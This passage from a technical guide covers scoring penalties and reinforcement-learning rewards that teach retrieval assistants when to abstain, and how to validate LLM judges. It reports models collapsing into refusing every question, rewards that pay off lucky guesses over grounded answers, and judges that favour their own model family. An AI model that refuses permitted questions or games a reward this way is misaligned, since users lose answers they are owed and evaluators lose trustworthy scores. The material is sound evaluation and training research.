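| **Insufficient context** | −h | +1 |

Let *s* be the chance that the context is sufficient, as the model would estimate it from the passages. If the model always answers correctly from sufficient context, then:

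expected score for answering = s − (1 − s) × h

expected score for refusing = (1 − s) − s × r

Answering pays when the first is larger, which gives:

s > (1 + h) ÷ (2 + h + r)

The next table shows the formula's scores for three of the assistants from the section on refusals. That test had 100 questions with sufficient context, of which the selective assistant refused 15, and 100 without, of which it refused 70. The scores are averages per question, calculated as if every answer from sufficient context were right.

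| h | r | Threshold | Always refuses | Never refuses | Refuses selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the assistant that refuses everything scores better than the selective one. A team that raised the penalty for missed refusals to 3 but didn't penalize over-refusals would therefore pick an assistant that never helps anyone. A 1-point penalty for each over-refusal brings the threshold back to 0.67 and restores the ranking in the second row.

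The result also depends on the mix of questions. If only one question in ten had insufficient context, the selective assistant would outscore the one that always refuses, 0.745 to 0.10, even with h = 3 and r = 0. A scheme that works on a realistic sample can therefore reward blanket refusal on a test with many unanswerable questions.

Real models also make mistakes when the context is sufficient. If the model answers correctly from sufficient context with probability *a*, the threshold becomes:

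s > (1 + h) ÷ (1 + r + a × (1 + h))

With *h* = 3, *r* = 0 and *a* = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.87. If *a* is below 0.75, refusing has a higher expected score than answering, even when the context is certain to be sufficient.

An operator can also choose the threshold first and then set the penalties to produce it. In the section on escalation, a call costing £5 and a mistake costing £20 implied a threshold of 75%. If h = 3 and the model reads its passages perfectly, a penalty of one third of a point for each over-refusal gives that threshold, because 4 ÷ (5 + ⅓) = 0.75.

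### Turning the score into a training reward

Developers can also use these points to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The studies below all use a method called GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same question, and the software compares each reply's reward with the group's average:

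advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compares two rewards. The binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model writes a group of two answers, one a refusal and the other wrong. Under the binary reward both get −1, so the model does not learn to prefer the refusal. Under the three-way reward they get 0 and −1, and their advantages are +1 and −1. If the group instead contains a right answer and a refusal, the refusal's advantage is −1. A reward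 of 0 can therefore encourage or discourage refusing, depending on whether the model was able to find the answer.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on CRAG questions with retrieved documents. Two other rewards for refusing were also tried. The thresholds in the table come from the first formula in this section.

| Reward for refusing | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
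| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (three-way) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated refusals. With the three-way reward, the model made half as many mistakes and lost less than four points of accuracy. On a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model with the three-way reward refused 84.5% of the time, while the model with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong.

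Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for refusing, but this result depends on how they score the trained models. Their main measure subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so it has the same 50% threshold as the three-way reward. On that measure, a reward of 0 beats +0.5 by 37.2 to 34.7. If a refusal also earns half a point in the final score, which sets a 75% threshold, +0.5 wins by 51.6 to 49.2. A reward of 0 may therefore be wrong for a company that wants a 75% threshold.

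### When the model learns to refuse everything

A three-way reward can still lead to too many refusals. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without retrieved documents. With a fixed three-way reward and batches of 64, the model soon refused every question. Every reply in a group then earned 0, and learning stopped.

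The collapse comes from GRPO scoring each reply against the average for its group. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and refusals. Refusing earned more than the average in these groups, so the model learned to refuse before it learned to answer. Larger batches reduced the problem. In the main experiment, the model trained with the fixed reward refused to answer 53.6% of questions.

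KARL avoids this by adjusting the reward to what the model can currently do. If at least one reply in the group is right, a refusal gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, a refusal gets +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward to encourage the model to attempt answers, and in the second, all questions use the new reward.

The last two columns of this table score the results with penalties of 1 and 3, in points per 100 questions.

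| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score, h = 1 | Score, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL recovers many of the right answers that the fixed reward lost, but it also makes more mistakes. It scores better than the fixed reward when the penalty is below 1.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 60%, and worse above that. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL based on their own measure of reliability, on which it scores 66.8 and the fixed reward scores 59.8. The more cautious fixed-reward model would be the better choice for an operator when mistakes have serious consequences.

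Binary rewards can cause a collapse in the opposite direction. With only a binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped refusing altogether, and the second stage could not bring refusals back because training can only reinforce a refusal if the model sometimes writes one.

### Rewards that adapt to the question

Search agents are even more prone to collapse because refusing is much easier than completing a search. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for refusing. With a refusal reward of just 0.05 and no earlier training in how to search, the model refused 99.9% of questions. In theory, that reward makes refusing worthwhile only when the model is less than 5% likely to be right. But this threshold describes the best behaviour for a model that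 can already estimate its accuracy, and a model in training may settle on refusing long before it can do that.

Their alternative, AWA-RL, gives a larger reward for refusing harder questions. Before this stage of training, they measure how often the model answers each question correctly, and call that success rate *p*. The basic reward for refusing is:

1 − p^γ

The "courage" factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes refusing less attractive. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns a reward of about 0.02 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, and about 0.21 on one it gets right 30% of the time. If the success rate stayed the same during training, answering would earn a higher reward than refusing on questions the model gets right more than about 25% of the time. The software also lowers the reward when the model refuses too many questions in a batch, and raises it when the model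 refuses too few.

The next results are for a model that was first trained on 5,000 examples of successful searches and was then less prone to refuse. They are averages over three sets of questions that each require several facts.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 |
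| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 29.7 |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 |

The researchers recommend γ = 0.2, which raised precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) from 55.9% to 66.2% while lowering accuracy by only 2.3 points. The share of questions answered correctly was also about four points higher than with a fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of mistakes. At the more cautious settings in the last two rows, however, the adaptive and fixed rewards performed nearly equally well. The clearest advantage of the adaptive reward is that it prevented the collapse in the model without earlier search training. With γ = 0.2, that model refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly.

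The experiment in *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest of these to a document assistant. Its models answer from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. CalibraRL changes the rewards for both answers and refusals.

For an answer, the reward depends on the model's confidence *c*, which is the average probability it gave to the words it wrote. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

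2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

A wrong answer scores −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30% confidence. A right answer scores close to 1 if the model was confident and slightly less if it was not.

The reward for a refusal depends on the model's other replies to the same question. The software counts the right and wrong answers among them and estimates the probability *q* that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. The reward is 0.5 × (2*q* − 1). For example, refusing earns 0.39 if one answer was right and four were wrong (*q* = 0.89), and −0.39 if those counts are reversed.

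The table compares CalibraRL with a fixed three-way reward, using shares calculated from the paper's averages over three question sets.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed three-way | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed three-way | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

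For Qwen, CalibraRL produces more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the fixed reward. For Llama, it mostly makes the model more cautious. With a penalty of 1, the two Llama models score almost the same (21.9 for the fixed reward and 21.8 for CalibraRL), and CalibraRL leads with any larger penalty. With a penalty of 3, both would score below zero, so an assistant that refused everything would beat them. A model's score is positive only if the share of its attempted answers that are right exceeds the threshold.

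All four studies reward answers mainly for matching a reference. In the AWA-RL study, an LLM judge also assessed the quality of the agent's citations during training, but the TruthRL and CalibraRL rewards described here do not depend on whether the passages support the answer. Under those rewards, a model could earn the full reward with a lucky guess or a fact from memory. The broadband company would also need to include a groundedness verdict in its reward, or training could make its assistant better at guessing the company's terms. The studies' models are also small and date from 2024, so larger models may respond differently to the same rewards.

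### When mistakes have different costs

A single penalty treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which may be trivial in one conversation but essential in a hospital that uses it to confirm a patient's treatment. A single penalty would make the model too cautious in the first case or too bold in the second.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. They argue that even an arbitrary penalty allows fair grading if the question states it. A test can use several penalties and check whether the model adjusts. This approach suits a benchmark, which measures whether a model can follow a threshold, but it doesn't help an operator decide which threshold to set.

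A company is in a better position to set the penalties because it knows its products and sees its customers' complaints. It can divide questions into a few groups and choose a threshold for each. The broadband company might use 50% for questions about router lights, where a wrong answer wastes a few minutes, and 90% for questions about fees. The penalties for a wrong answer would be 1 point and 9 points. The assistant would lose 45 points for five wrong answers about fees but only 5 for five about router lights, so a combined total would mostly reflect the fees. Reporting the groups separately makes it easier to see whether the assistant has improved on either.

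Grouping by question still misses differences within an answer, such as a reply about fees that gives the right amount and the wrong deadline. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories for such replies. For longer answers, the company can apply the same reasoning to each claim by asking how confident the model should be before it states a price or a date.

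### When the model misjudges its confidence

A threshold, like the escalation rule, works only if the model's confidence is accurate. CalibraRL measures that accuracy with expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Before training, the gap for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions was 0.318, and many of its wrong answers had confidence above 80%. Training for correct answers can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 OpenAI result in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

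One reply is that the scorer does not need to know the model's confidence, because the points depend only on what the model did and whether it was right. An overconfident model loses points for its mistakes, as it should. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest testing "behavioral calibration", or whether the model answers and refuses at the right times when the stated threshold changes.

An operator can do this by running the same questions with different thresholds in the prompt. Suppose the assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions at a threshold of 50% and gets 660 right. At 75%, it answers 600 of those 800 and gets 540 right. Of the 200 questions it dropped, it had answered 120, or 60%, correctly. That rate is between the two thresholds, so as a group these questions were worth answering at 50% but not at 75%. If it had answered 180 of them correctly, or 90%, it would be refusing questions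 that it should still answer at 75%.

Calibration can also improve with training. CalibraRL reduced the average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions, although the error for Llama on Natural Questions was still 0.193. A company that can't retrain the model can adjust the instruction instead. If the assistant is right only 65% of the time when it reports 75% confidence, the company can try asking for 85% confidence and measure the result on new questions. It should keep the penalty at 3, because a mistake is still just as harmful.

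## How far the judge's verdicts can be trusted

Most of the scores described so far depend on an LLM judge, and judges make mistakes. A team can measure those mistakes by having people label some of the same replies. It can then correct an overall rate, but it still won't know which individual verdicts are wrong.

### Comparing a judge with human labels

To validate its judge, the broadband company would give human labellers a sample of replies and everything the judge had. The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each reply. The annotators in *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models reason about cultural norms, worked this way and agreed with each of two judges about 86% of the time. In *NormGym* (2026), a test of how models learn social rules, 31 participants saw the judge's rating and reasons before giving their own view. They generally agreed with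 the judge, but this is weaker evidence because people may hesitate to contradict a plausible explanation they have just read.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on who the human labellers are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with three experts but 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers. The broadband company should therefore choose labellers from staff who know its articles, and report who they were.

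People also disagree with each other, which limits how much a judge can be expected to agree with them. In *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations in RAG answers, Llama 3.1 70B judged whether a source supported a statement. On 100 of these narrow judgments, its average kappa with two human assessors was 0.68, close to the 0.71 between the assessors. But such comparisons can overstate how well a judge does relative to people. Researchers often pool several people's labels, which removes some individual error, then measure the judge against the pool and the people only against each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) used a matched baseline for the humans, and the humans did better overall on all three benchmarks.

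### Why 90% agreement can mean little

Suppose the company's staff label 100 replies and find unsupported claims in 10. Three very different judges could each agree with them on 90 replies.

| Judge | Faulty replies flagged, out of 10 | Clean replies flagged, out of 90 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Misses half the faults | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
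| Finds every fault | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.62 |

The first judge is useless, and its 90% comes entirely from the share of clean replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. In the second row, the judge and the staff each call 90% of replies clean, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most it could be, which here is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44.

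Kappa still doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Two separate rates do:

- sensitivity = faulty replies flagged ÷ all faulty replies
- specificity = clean replies passed ÷ all clean replies

The second judge has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.94, and the third has 1.00 and 0.89. (Some papers count a correct reply as the positive result, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.) Chhabra and colleagues report that Dell's judge agreed with experts about hallucination on 88% of 60 replies. If the experts found no hallucination in 88% of those replies, a judge that passed every reply would have had the same agreement rate.

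A random sample may contain too few faulty replies to measure sensitivity. If a judge catches seven out of ten faulty replies, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. The company can label a larger sample or add faulty replies from customer complaints, as long as their faults resemble those the judge will normally check.

A judge's average score can be close to the human raters' average even when the two disagree on individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given the retrieved text and scored a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Its average groundedness score was 1.667, close to the human raters' 1.632, but their agreement on individual answers, measured by kappa, was only 0.40.

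### How accurate the FACTS judges are

FACTS Grounding is one of the best-known groundedness tests, and its judges make many mistakes. Before choosing the judges for version 2, Cheng and colleagues tested several models and two prompts against human labels on 320 replies, about 79% of them grounded. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded replies.

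| Judge | Ungrounded replies flagged, out of 68 | Grounded replies flagged, out of 252 | Accuracy | F1, ungrounded | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt (chosen) | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new prompt (chosen) | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 50.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19 | 18 | 79.1% | 36.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 24.7 | 56.9 |
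| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 44.1 |

Both chosen judges are less accurate than a judge that passes every reply. Choosing them was still sensible, because the most accurate judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded replies. But more than half of the replies that each chosen judge flagged were grounded, and kappa is only about 0.31 for the chosen Gemini model and 0.32 for GPT-5.

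Gemini nonetheless flagged 23% of replies, close to the human rate of 21%, because its 42 false flags roughly cancelled out the 35 ungrounded replies it missed. GPT-5 flagged 36%. The leaderboard's margins of error are about two points for most models. Sampling 1,719 requests would produce roughly that much error by itself, so the margins do not seem to allow for the judges' mistakes. A gap of three or four points between two models may therefore mean less than it appears to.

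### Twenty-one judges compared

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of judges. In March and April 2026, the researchers collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models dating from 2024 to early 2026. They used three tests in which a judge chooses the better of two replies: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts; JudgeBench, with 350 items that have objectively correct answers; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

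The table shows six of the judges. Position bias is how far the first-shown reply's share of wins is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Repeatability is how consistently the judge gives the same verdict over repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Both columns are for MT-Bench.

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Position bias | Repeatability |
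|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.038 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.004 | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.083 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.125 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.192 | 0.992 |

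On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels (first reply, second reply or tie), chance agreement is one third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap is probably because their agreement figure leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The average gap was smaller on the other tests, at about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

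A judge's rank also depended heavily on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench barely separates the 21 judges, whose kappas all fall between 0.38 and 0.51, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also the most biased by position. A judge that always prefers the first reply will give the same verdict every time, so repeatability is not evidence of accuracy. Harder questions made many judges less stable. For example, when the order of the replies changed, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of pairs in the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench.

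The researchers predicted that three reasoning models would have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They turned off or limited the models' reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so judges that reason at length might do better. They recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa, swap the order of replies, repeat each run at least three times and use at least two different tests. None of their tests includes retrieved passages, so the company would still need to test its judge on its own articles.

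### Biases that matter when the judge has the context

Position bias affects judges that compare replies shown in order. It doesn't affect a judge that checks one reply against the articles, because there is no second reply to prefer, but several other biases still do.

A judge's own knowledge can distort its verdicts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade only against the reference. They then swapped the reference for a wrong one. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected candidates that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every question set. Larger models were not consistently better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved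 the problem.

A groundedness judge with this bias would pass true claims that the articles don't support and reject grounded claims that it believes are false. The risk is small for the company's fees, which a judge is unlikely to know, and greater for general facts such as consumer law. The company can test for the bias by changing a few figures in the articles and checking whether the verdicts change to match.

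Judges also favour their own model family, even when the criteria leave little room for opinion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge one another on criteria that a program could verify. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but these errors were rare because it was right 97% of the time overall. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the preference was statistically clear for only two judges. On HealthBench's more subjective criteria, the preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that describe faults were more vulnerable to this bias than those that describe good features.

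In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. They favoured their own answers about as much with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26). Retrieved context may not prevent this bias either, since Claude Haiku's lead in Mohammadi's pilot disappeared when Haiku was no longer the judge. Choosing a judge from another company helps, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

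A judge's preference for confident wording is a particular danger when scoring groundedness, because changing "may" to "will" makes a reply both more confident and less supported. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested the effect of making one of two answers sound more assertive. Verdicts shifted towards that answer by at most 2 percentage points with one judging prompt, 4–11 points with an ordinary prompt, and 8–14 points with a prompt that had the judge assess qualities such as fluency and authority. A groundedness rubric should therefore leave style out and explicitly tell the judge to compare the reply's qualifiers with those in the context.

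The evidence on whether answer length affects verdicts is mixed. In Norman and colleagues' study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), harmless padding produced a bias of about 0.13 for the strongest judges and 0.547 for the weakest. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge's susceptibility to length rose from 0.075 in English to 0.250 in Hindi. These studies use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. A company that serves customers in several languages should validate its judge in each.

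### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a team knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true share of faulty replies from the share that the judge flags. A judge flags some faulty replies correctly and some clean ones by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

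true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the broadband company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 10% of 1,000 replies. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 54 | 23 | 77 |
| Clean | 46 | 877 | 923 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

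The correction adjusts the average but leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. It implies that about 46 of the 100 flagged replies are clean and 23 of the 900 passed replies are faulty, but it doesn't show which ones. A person still has to read a flagged reply before anyone acts on it.

Raw rates also make improvements look smaller than they are. If the company halved its true rate from 20% to 10%, this judge's flagged rate would fall only from 18% to 11.5%.

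The corrected rate has a wide margin of error because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the confidence interval. If the company had measured its judge on 100 faulty and 100 clean replies, the 95% interval around 7.7% would run from 0% to about 14%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most replies are clean. With the same total of 200, the paper's allocation rule gives about 43 faulty and 157 clean replies, which would narrow the interval to about 1–13%.

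Labelling 200 randomly chosen replies by hand and ignoring the judge would give a narrower interval, about 4–11%. Hand labelling alone also gave narrower intervals than the correction for all seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' replies. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to beat hand labelling alone. The main advantage of the correction is that a company can reuse the judge's error rates to score many later batches, as long as those rates don't change.

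### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. When this number is small, a slight error in the estimates can change the result a lot. The formula can also give an impossible answer. With a specificity of 0.95, a flagged rate of 3% would imply a true rate of −3%, which means the specificity estimate is too low for this batch or the sample is too small.

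A judge can rank two models wrongly when it is better at spotting one model's mistakes than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was almost guessing on Gemma's answers (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, and the true difference fell well outside the interval around this estimate.

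Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The PPI++ method starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler concludes that with a judge this poor, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula. The broadband company should therefore measure the judge's error rates on each version's replies before comparing two versions of its assistant.

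No formula can recover a defect rate if nothing is flagged. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge did write notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with order confirmation or the cart. But the rubric had no category for these problems, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice", and the gate did not use the judge's quality scores anyway. A company can catch this kind of fault by running a few known bad conversations through the whole system.

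### False flags and large penalties

If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −h, a false flag lowers a reply's score by 1 + h points, because the reply loses the point it earned and also takes the penalty. The same judge can therefore be adequate when h is small and unusable when h is large. The table shows the average score under two judges for an assistant that answers every question with no unsupported claims. The second judge falsely flags one clean reply in six, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the FACTS validation.

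| Penalty (h) | Cost of one false flag | Score, specificity 0.95 | Score, specificity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.67 |

With the second judge, any penalty above 5 gives the perfect assistant a negative score, so an assistant that refused every question would score higher. Training on those verdicts would teach a model to refuse. Missed faults reward guessing, but they won't reliably offset the false flags. If the company wants a penalty of 9 for wrong answers about fees, it should have another judge or a person confirm each flag before the penalty applies.

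### Making the verdicts more reliable

Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the figure stays at 80%. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, majority voting helped little because the judges' errors were correlated. Pombal and colleagues had more success with judges from five model families. Majority voting reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. A second judge can also show which conclusions depend on the choice of judge. Dell's second judge picked the same winner but gave it a lower score.

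Agreement should be reported separately for each kind of verdict. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on seven criteria for replies to people showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but for individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The broadband company's judge might likewise recognise refusals very reliably but often miss it when an answer changes "may" to "will".

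Any change to the rubric, the prompt or the judge calls for a new validation. In the FACTS tests, a slightly modified prompt raised the number of replies that GPT-5 flagged from 37 to 115. If only the prompt's wording changes, the team can rerun the judge on replies that people have already labelled, but people need to relabel those replies if the definition of a fault changes. Providers also update hosted models without notice, so it is worth rerunning the judge on the labelled set from time to time.

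Finally, margins of error should treat the conversation as the unit, not the claim. Five claims in one reply may all be wrong because of the same missing article, so 1,000 claims from 200 conversations contain less information than 1,000 separate cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 compared scientists' and AI systems' comments on 82 papers, deals with this by resampling whole papers. Applied to the broadband company, the procedure has four steps:

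1. Draw conversations at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and calculate the flagged rate.
2. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity that reflect the number of human labels behind each.
3. Apply the correction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two versions of the assistant on the same questions, the company should draw questions and keep both versions' replies to each one together.
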